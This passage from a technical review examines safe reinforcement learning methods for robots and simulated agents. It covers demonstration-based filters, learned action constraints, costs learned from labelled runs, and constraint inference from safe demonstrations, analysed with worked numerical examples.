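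Filters that use the nearest demonstration in each set did the opposite. They nearly eliminated crashes on the pendulum without reducing reward, but on Hopper they stopped the agent from learning. In the most extreme case, shown in the last row of the table, Hopper never crashed because it hardly moved. A likely cause is that the recordings came from an agent in the middle of training. An inexperienced agent falls soon after starting, so the last ten steps of its run look much like the opening of any other run. One such recording is enough to end an episode when only the nearest demonstration counts, whereas an average gives it a weight of one fiftieth.

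No filter in the table therefore works well on all three tasks. Correia and Alexandre acknowledge that finding a good one may take trial and error. On a physical robot, trying a poor filter could cause more crashes or waste a training run.

They also say that records of states lead to far fewer crashes than records of states and actions, for the same task and filter. Their figures do not support this for the two filters they tested in both forms. With SAC on Hopper, for instance, MeanBothW5 had a crash rate of 9 per cent with either kind of record, and on Walker2d the rate was 8 per cent with states alone and 11 per cent with actions included.

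Small sets of demonstrations were nearly as good as large ones. Using MeanDemoW5 with MeanDemoW10 and SAC, Correia and Alexandre obtained the following crash rates:

| Demonstrations in each set | Hopper | Double pendulum | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 13% | 22% | 13% |
| 50 | 11% | 22% | 13% |

On Hopper, most of the drop from 64 per cent came with the first ten safe and first ten unsafe recordings. On the pendulum, the filter did not suit the task, and adding recordings did not improve it.

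### Computing time

The comparison at every step takes a lot of computation. An alignment table has as many entries as the product of the two lengths, so comparing a 500-step run with 100 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each would require 50 million entries for a single decision. Trimming the run and the demonstrations to five steps each reduces this to 2,500. MeanBothW5, which does this, lengthened training by about a fifth with SAC and by 39 to 47 per cent with TD3. Using MeanDemoW5 with MeanDemoW10 lengthened training by roughly half with SAC and doubled it with TD3. Training with the slowest filter, which included actions in the comparison, took 33 times as long as plain TD3 on Walker2d.

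Some of this computing time may be avoidable. DEFENDER uses FastDTW, an approximation intended to save time and memory. Wu and Keogh (2020, *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates*) report that FastDTW is much slower than the exact calculation in any realistic data-mining application. They did not test DEFENDER, but the exact calculation would have a further advantage there if the record of the run is untrimmed, because each new state adds only one row to the table and the algorithm can reuse the earlier rows.

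### How general is it?

DEFENDER is task-agnostic only in a weak sense, because each new task needs new recordings. Correia and Alexandre trained an unprotected SAC agent and recorded a run after each episode, then chose the filters by replaying unprotected episodes from the same three tasks. Both steps involve the kind of crash that the filter is meant to prevent. The simulator also ended an episode whenever the robot reached an unsafe state, so it already had a working test for danger. Outside a simulator, an engineer would need old records of failures and would have little chance to test a filter before choosing it.

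The account of DEFENDER in Correia's thesis repeats the same experiments and does not test transfer to another task. Transfer is doubtful because the distance covers everything in the state, including how the robot performs its task. Suppose the safe demonstrations show Walker2d striding forwards and a new reward favours crouching. A crouching robot has a low body, as a falling one does, so the filter could stop every attempt.

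The comparison also cannot detect when a run is unlike any of the recorded demonstrations. A run with costs of 90 for the safe set and 91 for the unsafe set would continue, just like one with costs of 0.1 and 5. A new task is likely to produce many runs that are far from both sets. A fair test of transfer could use recordings of a robot walking forwards to protect one that is learning to walk backwards and count both crashes and needless stops.

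### Correcting actions instead of ending runs

Ending an episode is a drastic response when a small change of course would be enough. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, trained a neural network to output limits on the robot's next action. Their method, CERES, learns from single steps, each consisting of a state and an action. A step is a positive example if the robot can still avoid failure afterwards, and a negative example if failure is then inevitable, as when a car keeps accelerating past the point where it could brake in time.

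For each state, the network outputs several limits of the form $g_i x \le h_i$, where $x$ is the action written as a list of numbers. If the policy proposes an action outside the limits, a small optimisation finds the nearest one inside, and the robot carries that out instead. The training loss for an example is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\max_i\ \max(0,\ g_i x-h_i) & \text{if the example is positive,}\\[2pt] \min_i\ \max(0,\ h_i-g_i x) & \text{if the example is negative.}\end{cases}$$

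A safe action has to satisfy every limit, so its loss is its largest violation. An unsafe action has to break only one, so its loss is the smallest margin by which it satisfies a limit. Suppose a move can go at most 0.05 to the right and 0.08 up. A safe move of 0.07 right and 0.02 up exceeds the first limit by 0.02, so its loss is 0.02 and training loosens that limit. An unsafe move of 0.03 right and 0.02 up satisfies the limits by 0.02 and 0.06, so its loss is also 0.02, and training tightens the first limit until it excludes the move.

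Training could set every $g_i$ and $h_i$ to zero, which would make the loss zero without limiting any action. Pham and colleagues prevent this by giving every $g_i$ a length of 1. They also design the network so that at least one action always satisfies the limits, which ensures that the correction has a solution. However, a robot travelling fast towards a wall may have no safe action left, and the network will then still permit an unsafe one.

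Straight-line limits have another weakness. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right, any limits of this kind that allow both moves also allow the move halfway between them, which may lead into the obstacle. The network then has to either allow the collision or forbid one of the safe routes.

Pham and colleagues first tested the learned limits in a small maze with a hole in the floor. A person used a computer mouse to steer the agent to its target 500 times, which gave 7,228 positive examples. Software generated 15,994 negative examples, partly by trying moves around each recorded position and keeping those that caused an immediate failure. It also labelled the reverse of each recorded move as negative. Reversing a move is usually safe, so these labels confuse moving away from the target with being unsafe, and limits learned from them could obstruct an agent with a different target.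 In the original maze, the agent with learned limits started and finished with a higher reward than one without them.

### Learning which mistakes are recoverable

In the maze, software could check each move immediately. But when a robot has momentum, the action that makes a collision unavoidable may come many steps before it. The full version of CERES finds such actions by training a second policy, the recovery policy, only to avoid failure. After a run that ends in failure, the last step is negative, and any step followed by a long enough stretch without failure is positive. The steps in between are uncertain, so the algorithm runs the recovery policy from those states to see whether it can avoid failure.

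If the recovery policy survives for a set number of steps from a given state, the action that led to that state is labeled positive, and so are all earlier actions in the run. If it fails in all of a fixed number of attempts, that action and all later ones are labeled negative. Each test starts from the middle of the steps that are still uncertain and halves their number, so four tests are enough to label 15 steps. The procedure has to return the robot to any state it has visited, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. If the recovery policy is still weak, the procedure will also label recoverable situations as unrecoverable, which will make the limits too strict.

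The early limits are unreliable because the network has few labelled examples. Pham and colleagues found that it helped to apply the correction with a probability equal to the share of examples the network currently classified correctly. An agent can therefore still collide during training.

Pham and colleagues compared CERES with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in mazes where the obstacles moved to random positions at the start of every episode. The agent controlled either its position or the force on its body. The limits depended partly on eight distance readings around the agent, so they could adapt to a new layout. This goes further than DEFENDER, which reuses recordings from a fixed task, although the goal was always to reach a target. The benefit of CERES was clearest when only the constraint network, and not the policy, received information about obstacles. When the policy had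 full information, the tasks were difficult for both methods. The paper reports rewards, which deduct 10 points for a collision, but doesn't count collisions separately.

### Can the agent manage without its filter?

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained with a filter may come to rely on it, which does no harm if the filter stays on after training. A related choice is which action to store for learning when the filter corrects one. Algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from the current policy's behaviour, have to store the action the policy proposed. CERES does this, and also keeps the corrected action to train the constraint network. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' behaviour, such as SAC, may store the corrected action instead and treat the filter as an expert. DEFENDER has no corrected action to store. Correia and Alexandre report no test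 of their trained agents with the filter switched off.

Fiorino (2026) ran such a test in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering*. The filter is a transformer, a neural network for sequences, that learns from safe runs alone. It uses the run so far to give each available action a probability. The filter blocks actions whose probability is below a threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest.

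In a simulation, the agent chose insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. Over 1,083,000 training steps, the filter reduced unsafe glucose readings from 245,859 to 10,152, or from about 23 per cent of steps to just under 1 per cent. After training, with the filter off, the agent kept glucose in the safe range 99.5 per cent of the time.

On a 5 by 5 grid with two fixed traps and one moving trap, an agent using the filter entered no trap in 35,215 training steps and still found the shortest route. The filter learned from 325 safe runs of 25 steps each, more than 8,000 steps in total. That is a lot of data for such a small grid, which has only about 990 combinations of free cell, trap timing and action because the moving trap repeats its pattern every nine steps.

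Fiorino trained a separate filter for each of the two problems. Because the transformer learns what safe demonstrators did, it can also block harmless actions that they never tried. In Fiorino's example, a moving trap occupies a cell only some of the time. If the recordings always avoid that cell, the filter permanently keeps the agent out of it, even if the best route runs through it.

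## Learning a cost or a rule from labelled runs

DEFENDER compares whole runs, so it cannot separate the harmful steps in an unsafe run from the harmless ones. A cost function that scores single steps can, so an agent with a new goal could go anywhere on the floor except the water. But when the labels cover only whole runs, the learning algorithm first has to work out which steps made a run unsafe, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

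### A score for every step

The simplest solution is to copy the run's label onto every step and treat the errors as noise. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* treats every state as either safe or unsafe and uses an evaluator's label for a segment as a noisy label for each state in it.

The simplest version of this approach depends heavily on the mix of recordings. Suppose ten wet crossings go along row 3, and forty dry ones go around (3,3) but pass through (4,3). The cell (4,3) then has ten "unsafe" labels and forty "safe" ones, so a classifier would give it a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. The water has only "unsafe" labels. If there were only five dry crossings, (4,3) would have ten "unsafe" labels and five "safe" ones, and the classifier would wrongly mark it as unsafe.

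Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, treat the label as a joint result of all the steps. Their network gives each step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being safe, and the run's probability of being safe is the product:

$$P(\tau)=\prod_t p_t .$$

For a run of three steps with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30, the product $P$ is 0.29, so one bad step is enough to make the whole run look unsafe. The network learns from run labels through cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The loss is $-\ln P$ for a safe run and $-\ln(1-P)$ for an unsafe one. In the example, it is 1.23 if the run was safe and 0.34 if it was unsafe.

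A single unsafe run is not enough to identify the unsafe step. For such a run, the slope of the loss with respect to $\ln p_t$ is $P/(1-P)$. In the example this is 0.41 at all three steps, so training pushes all three log-probabilities down equally. The network can learn to identify the third step only if steps like the first two also occur in safe runs, where training pushes their probabilities back up.

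With ten wet crossings and five dry ones, a model that multiplies cell scores can fit every label by giving water a probability near 0 and the other cells one near 1. The mix of wet and dry crossings then matters much less than it did with the copied labels.

However, the network scores actions as well as states, which leaves some ambiguity about which move is unsafe. The moves into the water from (2,3) and out of it to (4,3) both occur only in the wet runs, so the network could fit the labels equally well by assigning all the cost to the move out. An agent could then enter the water from the left and leave it upwards, and the learned cost would be zero. A checkpoint label after the second move would remove the ambiguity, because the run has already broken the rule by then.

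### When safety depends on the past

Some rules cannot be written as a cost on the current state and action because they depend on earlier steps. In one of Low and Kumar's tasks, a simulated car must not spend more than 15 per cent of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. Three steps outside are acceptable but a fourth breaks the rule, even if the car's position and speed are the same each time. Other tasks limit a robot's average speed over the last 50 steps.

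Low and Kumar therefore use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, $h_t$, from step to step as a summary of the run so far. The probability $p_t$ depends on this summary, the state and the action, so the same state and action can score well early in a run and badly later.

The agent needs the summary $h_t$ too, because a driver who doesn't know how many of the last 20 steps were outside the zone must either stay inside all the time or risk a violation. SafeSAC-H, the algorithm that Low and Kumar built on SAC, therefore gives $h_t$ to the policy along with the state. It also learns two value estimates: $Q_R$ predicts future reward, and $Q_\psi$ predicts the sum of the future log-probabilities $\ln p_t$, which is near zero when the rest of the run looks safe and strongly negative when it does not. The policy favours actions with a high $Q_R+\lambda Q_\psi$, plus SAC's usual bonus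 for randomness, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that adjusts during training.

The aim in the experiments was for at least 90 per cent of runs to be safe. Because value estimates add up over steps, the algorithm needs a condition on a sum, so it replaces the average probability with the average logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ln p_t\Big]\ \ge\ \ln 0.9\approx -0.105 .$$

By Jensen's inequality, any policy that meets this condition also has an average probability of at least 0.9, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the network gives 95 per cent of a policy's runs a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.95, but the average logarithm is −0.23, so $\lambda$ would keep rising. The stricter condition seems to help. When Low and Kumar adjusted $\lambda$ with the original condition instead, the agent missed the 90 per cent target on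 all seven simulated robot tasks. SafeSAC-H settled on safe policies on those tasks, with less reward than an unconstrained agent.

Removing $h_t$ from the policy and value estimates made the results worse on three of the seven tasks. On most of the others the agent still did fairly well, probably because the current state is often a good indication of what happened earlier; for example, a robot that is running fast now has usually been running fast for some time.

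The network classified 97 to 99 per cent of runs correctly, but it learned from about 400,000 labelled runs per task. An unconstrained agent produced these runs while learning, and a script labelled them using the true rule. This shows that a network can recover a history-dependent rule from run labels, though with far more data than a person could label.

### Getting by with thousands of labels

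With TraCeS, Low and colleagues reduced the number of labelled runs to a few thousand per task. They treat the product as a running score that gives the probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. In the three-step example, this score falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and then to 0.29. Each $p_t$ is the score after a step divided by the score before it. Since $p_t$ cannot exceed 1, the score never rises, which matches the assumption that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation.

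The negative logarithm of each ratio gives a cost, $\tilde c_t=-\ln p_t$. The three steps have costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 1.20, which total 1.23. The limit that corresponds to 90 per cent safe runs is 0.105. A standard constrained algorithm can use these costs and this limit without the true cost function or its limit.

In the main comparison, the true cost counted unsafe steps and the true limit was 25 per run. The reference agent used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and was given the true cost and limit. The "C-T" baseline was given neither, and learned a cost for each step and a limit at the same time. The table below shows six of the eight tasks.

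| Task | Reward, true cost known | Reward, TraCeS | Cost, true cost known | Cost, TraCeS | Cost, C-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 25.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 28.3 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| Ant | 3,313 | 2,885 | 14.4 | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2,373 | 2.1 | 22.4 | 99.7 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 1,611 | 29.1 | 17.1 | 284.2 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 2,211 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 16.7 |

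TraCeS stayed under the limit on all eight tasks, and C-T did so on three. Low and colleagues suggest that C-T's results are erratic because its prediction depends only on the difference between the limit and the run's total cost. A limit of 25 with a total of 20 therefore fits a label exactly as well as a limit of 30 with a total of 25. Many combinations fit the data, and some assign a cost to harmless steps.

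The method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* was given the cost limit but not the cost function, and it stayed under the limit on seven tasks. On Walker2d it had a lower cost (0.3) and a higher reward (2,798) than TraCeS, though it used almost three times as many labelled runs. On the Ant it was safer than TraCeS, but its reward was about a quarter lower.

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TraCeS broke the speed rule more often than the reference agent and also earned less reward. An agent that simply took more risks should have earned more, so the learned cost probably discouraged some useful, harmless behaviour. Low and colleagues do not claim to recover the true cost. The learned step costs tend to peak near the moment when a run's true total passes 25, whereas the true cost counts every unsafe step equally. On steps with no true cost, the learned cost is much lower than its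 average but not zero.

### Unsafe runs and a pile of unlabelled ones

TraCeS and SafeSAC-H learn by trial and error and observe the reward. Methods such as SafeMIL and OSIL instead imitate unlabelled recordings, using a few runs marked unsafe to decide which recordings to follow or how to depart from them.

SafeDICE, a 2023 method by Youngsoo Jang and others, is an early example. It treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of safe runs and runs like those marked unsafe, and subtracts the unsafe part. Suppose an action makes up 3 per cent of the unlabelled steps and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones, and 40 per cent of the unlabelled data is unsafe. Unsafe runs then account for 2 of the 3 percentage points (40 per cent of 5). Dividing the remaining point by the 60 per cent of data that is safe gives the action's frequency in safe runs, about 1.7 per cent. SafeDICE imitates each step with a weight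 based on this kind of calculation. In the paper on OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues object that real runs cover a range of costs, so the data rarely split into two clean groups. In their tests, SafeDICE performed much like plain imitation on most tasks.

SafeMIL borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a bag of examples. A run could serve as a bag of steps, but Burnwal and colleagues fill each bag with 128 short fragments of different runs. One bag comes from the marked unsafe runs and the other from the unlabelled ones. A network gives every step a cost $\hat c$ between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total over its $K$ fragments:

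$$S(B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t),\qquad
\mathcal L=-\ln\frac{e^{S(B_{\text{unsafe}})}}{e^{S(B_{\text{unsafe}})}+e^{S(B_{\text{unlabelled}})}} .$$

The loss falls as the unsafe bag's score rises above the unlabelled bag's. A bag of unlabelled runs can contain unsafe ones, so Burnwal and colleagues calculate the chance that it includes at least one safe run. If a tenth of the runs are safe, the chance is 81 per cent for a bag of 16 and almost 100 per cent for a bag of 128. They conclude that when the unlabelled bag includes a safe run, the unsafe bag should have the higher true cost, provided that all unsafe runs have about the same cost.

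In practice, SafeMIL needs a good share of clearly safer runs in the unlabelled data. In the data for the simulated swimmer, unsafe runs have an average cost of 167 and safe ones 10, so one safe run in a bag of 128 lowers the bag's average by only 1.2. Ordinary variation among the unsafe runs could easily hide that difference.

SafeMIL then imitates the unlabelled runs, weighting each one by $\exp(-\hat C/\beta)$, where $\hat C$ is its estimated total cost and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weight falls steeply as the cost rises. In a long run with a discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 100 times the average cost per step, so a run averaging 0.31 gets about a seventh of the weight of one averaging 0.30. Weighting single steps by $1-\hat c$ gave similar results on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues tried it.

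The table below shows how much more cost each policy's runs incurred than those of a reference policy that learned from true costs and rewards. T-REX-WBC makes the same kind of comparison as SafeMIL, but with single fragments instead of bags. The last column covers only the worst fifth of SafeMIL's runs.

| Task | Plain imitation | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL | SafeMIL, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
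| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 106.5 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 40.7 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 97.2 |

On the first three tasks, which have speed limits, SafeMIL was clearly the safest method and kept between 87 and 99 per cent of the reference policy's reward. The results on the navigation tasks are less convincing. T-REX-WBC was much safer on Point-Circle2, and even plain imitation did as well as SafeMIL on Point-Button1, where SafeMIL's cost was below the reference on average but 97 above it in the worst fifth of runs. Larger bags made the swimmer safer, but on Point-Goal1 bags of 1 and 8 were slightly safer than large ones.

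SafeMIL's loss compares the total costs of fragments of equal length, so adding 0.1 to the cost of every step leaves the loss unchanged. The learned cost therefore has no fixed zero, and the method does not learn a limit for it. SafeMIL doesn't need a limit because it only ranks recordings, but someone would have to choose one to reuse the cost for an agent with a new reward.

### Departing from the recordings

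OSIL learns its cost from a similar comparison between unsafe and unlabelled fragments, but the policy can do more than choose which recordings to follow. Burnwal and colleagues train a second network, $Q_{\tilde c}$, to predict the long-run cost of an action, and then minimise

$$-\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D_U}\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s_0\sim D_U}\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big],$$

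where $D_U$ is the unlabelled data and $s_0$ is a state where a run begins. The first term rewards imitation and the second penalises actions that lead to high costs later. The weight $\alpha$ grows when the policy's choices look more expensive than the recorded ones. If they cost one unit more on average, for example, $\alpha$ is about 2.7 times its base value. No limit appears in the formula, so OSIL pushes the estimated cost down without aiming for a particular level.

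To justify imitating the recordings when no rewards are available, Burnwal and colleagues give a bound on the policy's expected reward $J(\pi)$:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi_U)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\max}} .$$

Here $\pi_U$ is the policy behind the recordings, $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any one action can change the expected future reward, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of $20\epsilon$ even when the divergence is only 0.01. But it shows why the recorded policy has to be good at the task, since staying close to a poor policy guarantees only a poor reward.

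The experiments used 50 unsafe runs per task, plus every run in a public dataset that earned more than half the maximum reward. Point-Circle2 had 673 of these high-reward runs, and performance declined as the researchers cut them to 500, 200 and 100. They name the need for many high-reward runs as a key limitation. Averaged over six tasks, OSIL's cost relative to the reference policy was nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline's. On Point-Circle2, OSIL still beat the baselines when a fifth of the runs labelled unsafe were ordinary ones.

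Part of OSIL's advantage comes from an extra training loss that gives steps from the same five-step fragment similar internal representations. Removing this loss raised the cost on every task except the swimmer. However, the loss may also make it harder to identify which steps caused a violation. OSIL computes the cost as a linear function of the representation, so steps next to a violation will tend to receive a similar cost even if they were harmless.

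*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) trains a policy without learning a cost function. Its method, TraC, scores a run by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under one that simply imitates the data. Training raises the score of desirable runs and lowers that of undesirable ones, so the policy itself acts as the classifier. Sorting the runs requires each run's total reward and total cost, and a known cost limit. The undesirable set also includes safe runs with low rewards, so the method doesn't separate danger from poor performance. It produces a policy for one task and no separate rule that an agent with another goal could use.

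### Fitting a rule that people can read

If an engineer knows the form of a rule but not its numbers, the algorithm has much less to learn. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) write the form in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. For a running robot, the rule is "always, not (speed above $u_{\max}$)", and the algorithm has to find the speed limit $u_{\max}$.

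The logic gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For the speed rule, this is the smallest value of $u_{\max}-u_t$ during the run. With a limit of 3.2, a run with speeds of 2.9, 3.3 and 3.1 has a robustness of −0.1. The algorithm looks for thresholds that give safe runs positive values and unsafe runs negative ones, by minimising the average of the share of safe runs the rule rejects and the share of unsafe runs it accepts. This average changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so it has no useful gradient. Yifru and Baheri therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which tries one set of thresholds at a time and chooses the next using a statistical model of the earlier results.

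The search begins with ten safe and ten unsafe runs. Once it has found thresholds, an agent trains under the resulting rule, with a cost of 1 for every step that breaks the rule. The agent then produces 50 new runs for an expert to label. If enough are safe, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the search starts again with the new runs added to the data. In the experiments, a script using the true rule replaced the expert. The number of labelled runs below is the initial 20 plus 50 times the average number of rounds.

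| Task | Numbers to learn | Labelled runs | Share of safe runs needed to stop | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 470 | 90% | 2.5% |
| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 870 | 75% | 5.3% |
| Running under a speed limit | 1 | 320 | 90% | 0% |

These numbers are far smaller than those for SafeSAC-H or TraCeS, though well above the 20 runs at the start. Some of the learned rules also contain large errors despite their low error rates. For the running robot, the algorithm learned a speed limit of 3.35, while the true limit was 3.21. The learned rule made no mistakes on the test data only because no test run had a top speed between the two limits. An agent that maximises reward has an incentive to run at those speeds, which the learned rule wrongly allows.

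The hazard task has a more serious error. Each hazard is a circle of radius 0.4, and the learned rule places one of them 0.6 from its true position, so the rule classifies that hazard's true centre as safe. The misclassification rate could still be as low as 5.3 per cent if most unsafe runs also touched another hazard. Yifru and Baheri recorded 24.3 violations per episode on this task at the end of training, compared with 4.9 for an agent that knew the true rule and 48.8 for one with no constraint.

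A readable rule is still easier to reuse. An engineer can compare the learned positions with a map, correct any that are wrong, and see that nothing in the rule refers to the goal. The hazard task gives some support for reuse, because the goal moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it and the same rule had to work for each new goal.

However, the template supplies much of the knowledge. In the hazard task, it specifies the number of hazards (eight), their circular shape and their size. The method learns positions and limits on speed but not durations, so it could not have discovered the 20-step window in Low and Kumar's car task. It cannot learn a rule outside the template, just as SABRE cannot learn one outside its list of candidates. The engineer would have to notice from the remaining errors that the template was wrong.

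### Steps that merely accompany danger

All of these methods learn from differences between safe and unsafe runs, but a step can be more common in unsafe runs without causing harm. Low and colleagues state explicitly that TraCeS gives a step a high cost if it occurs disproportionately in rejected runs, and almost none if similar steps are common in accepted ones.

Suppose the only unsafe recordings are straight crossings along row 3, and the only safe ones go from (1,1) along the bottom row and up the right-hand column to (5,5). The cells (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3) then appear only in unsafe runs, and the labels don't distinguish between them. A cost that forbids all three fits the labels perfectly, but with a limit of zero, it would prevent a robot from ever completing an errand at (4,3). More recordings of the same two routes would not show which of the three cells are safe.

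The benchmarks can hide this kind of error. In SafeMIL's data for the Ant, the unsafe runs earned an average reward of 2,865 and the safe ones 1,865. The reward and the safety rule both depend on speed, so a network that had learned to penalise any sign of success would also have kept the robot under the speed limit. On Point-Goal1, the two groups earned nearly the same reward, so the network could not use it to tell them apart. SafeMIL's excess cost there was about half that of plain imitation, compared with about one forty-fifth on the Ant, and its reward was 14 per cent lower. Navigation may simply be harder to learn, but the difference would also be expected if the network had learned to penalise success on the speed tasks.

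OSIL provides a more direct test, because Burnwal and colleagues also ran it with the true cost. The results were almost identical on the three speed tasks. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, the agent with the learned cost was safe but earned less reward than the agent with the true cost, which would happen if the learned cost also penalized harmless steps. The learned cost totals only partly matched the true totals on these two tasks.

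A logical template limits which quantities a learned rule can use, but the rule may still rely on one that is only correlated with the danger. For example, suppose a car is unsafe only when it leaves the track, and an engineer supplies a template for a speed limit. Fast cars leave the track more often, so the search will find a limit that separates many safe runs from unsafe ones. The rule will look sensible, but it will slow the car on straights where speed is harmless and still allow it to leave the track slowly.

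SafeMIL, OSIL, TraCeS and SafeSAC-H each tested their learned cost on the same task they learned it from. In such a test, a harmless step that accompanied danger in the recordings usually still does, and the agent loses little by avoiding it. With a new goal, that step may be the only way forward. The best protection against penalising harmless steps is to record safe runs that repeat as much of the unsafe ones as possible, as the dry crossing through (2,3) and (4,3) does on the floor. Someone has to record these runs on purpose, because separate collections of accidents and good performances will rarely contain them.

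## Inferring the constraint when only safe runs exist

One of the two recordings used earlier to locate the water was unsafe, but a learner may be able to infer the constraint from safe runs alone. If a demonstrator who wants to save steps passes up a shorter route, something on that route was probably forbidden. A counterfactual trajectory is a run that the demonstrator could have made for more reward but did not. It can replace an unsafe demonstration, so nobody has to record one by driving into the water.

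### What a detour reveals

Suppose the only recording is the crossing from (1,3) to (5,3) along row 4. It takes six steps and the straight line takes four, so at least one of (2,3), (3,3) and (4,3) is unsafe, but we can't tell which from this run. The run enters seven cells, which must be dry, and leaves the other 18 undecided, which allows 262,144 different sets of wet cells. The straight line is the only shorter route, and knowing that it is unsafe excludes only the one eighth of those sets in which all three of its middle cells are dry.

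Even this modest conclusion depends on knowing the demonstrator's reward. If the demonstrator took the detour along row 4 partly to check the stock on shelves there, a learner that counted only steps would infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, and that most methods take the reward as given to narrow them down.

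The demonstrator must also be good at the task. If the straight line were dry, a six-step crossing would be 50 per cent longer than necessary. The detour is therefore evidence of a constraint only if the demonstrator's runs are always less than 50 per cent longer than the best safe run. A demonstrator who is careless or never noticed the shorter route makes harmless places look forbidden.

Finally, the inference about safety holds only if the demonstrator could have taken the better route. A ridge between (1,3) and (2,3) might stop a robot with small wheels, and its detour would then not be evidence that the better route is unsafe. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both safety limits and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but a particular car stays below 100 km/h because of the law and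 below 4 m/s² because of its engine. A car with a more powerful engine should inherit the speed limit but not the acceleration limit, and we can't tell from the recordings alone which limit is which.

### Searching for cheaper routes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turned this inference into an algorithm. It requires the cost each demonstrator was minimising (here, the opposite of reward), the robot's equations of motion, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each run. Any run that obeys the equations of motion and control limits, has the same start and goal as an optimal demonstration, and has a lower cost must break the unknown constraint.

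On a small grid, a computer can list every run that scores better than the demonstration. For continuous motion, Chou and colleagues sample these runs with an algorithm called hit-and-run, which treats each run as a point in the space of all runs. The algorithm starts from one better-scoring run, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps the run physically possible and better than the demonstration, and repeats. Over time, the samples spread evenly over the set of better-scoring runs.

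The next step divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ an unknown $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, a standard kind of optimisation over whole numbers, then looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}} O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper run}} O(z)\ \ge\ 1$$

for every demonstration and every sampled run. To find out which cells are certainly unsafe, the algorithm sets each undecided cell to 0 in turn and checks whether a solution still exists. With the row 4 crossing alone, every cell passes this check, so none is certainly unsafe. Adding the earlier safe crossing through (2,3) and (4,3) sets both of those cells to 0. If (3,3) were 0 as well, the sum along the straight line would be 0, so (3,3) must be unsafe.

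If a run has a higher reward than the demonstration and differs from it at ten points, at least one of those points must be unsafe, but the comparison doesn't identify which. Chou and colleagues therefore also keep most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch of it. If moving a single point increases the reward, the new point must be unsafe.

They measured the benefit on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. The robot could also move diagonally. The table shows how many unsafe sets remained possible after each demonstration.

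| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and cheaper runs | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. Recording more tasks often resolves this kind of ambiguity but would not help here, because any more efficient run, whatever its start and goal, passes through both cells or neither.

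A theorem in the same paper limits what a learner can prove from optimal runs, however many it has. To be certain that one state on a run that scores better than the demonstration is unsafe, the learner must know that all the others are safe. The unsafe state must therefore be within one step of a safe state, so the learner can be certain only about an outer shell of the unsafe region, one step thick. If the water covered a 3 by 3 block in the middle of the floor, the learner could not prove that the centre cell was wet, because every route to it crosses another wet cell. A robot that moves one cell at a time would still be safe, but a drone that could land directly on the centre cell would not.

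The region that can be classified with certainty is often even smaller. When cost is path length, a demonstrator moving in a straight line has no shorter alternative, so straight stretches give no information about the ground beside them. Chou and colleagues can fill in the rest with a prior assumption, such as that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. This improved the maps in their experiments but removed the guarantee of correctness.

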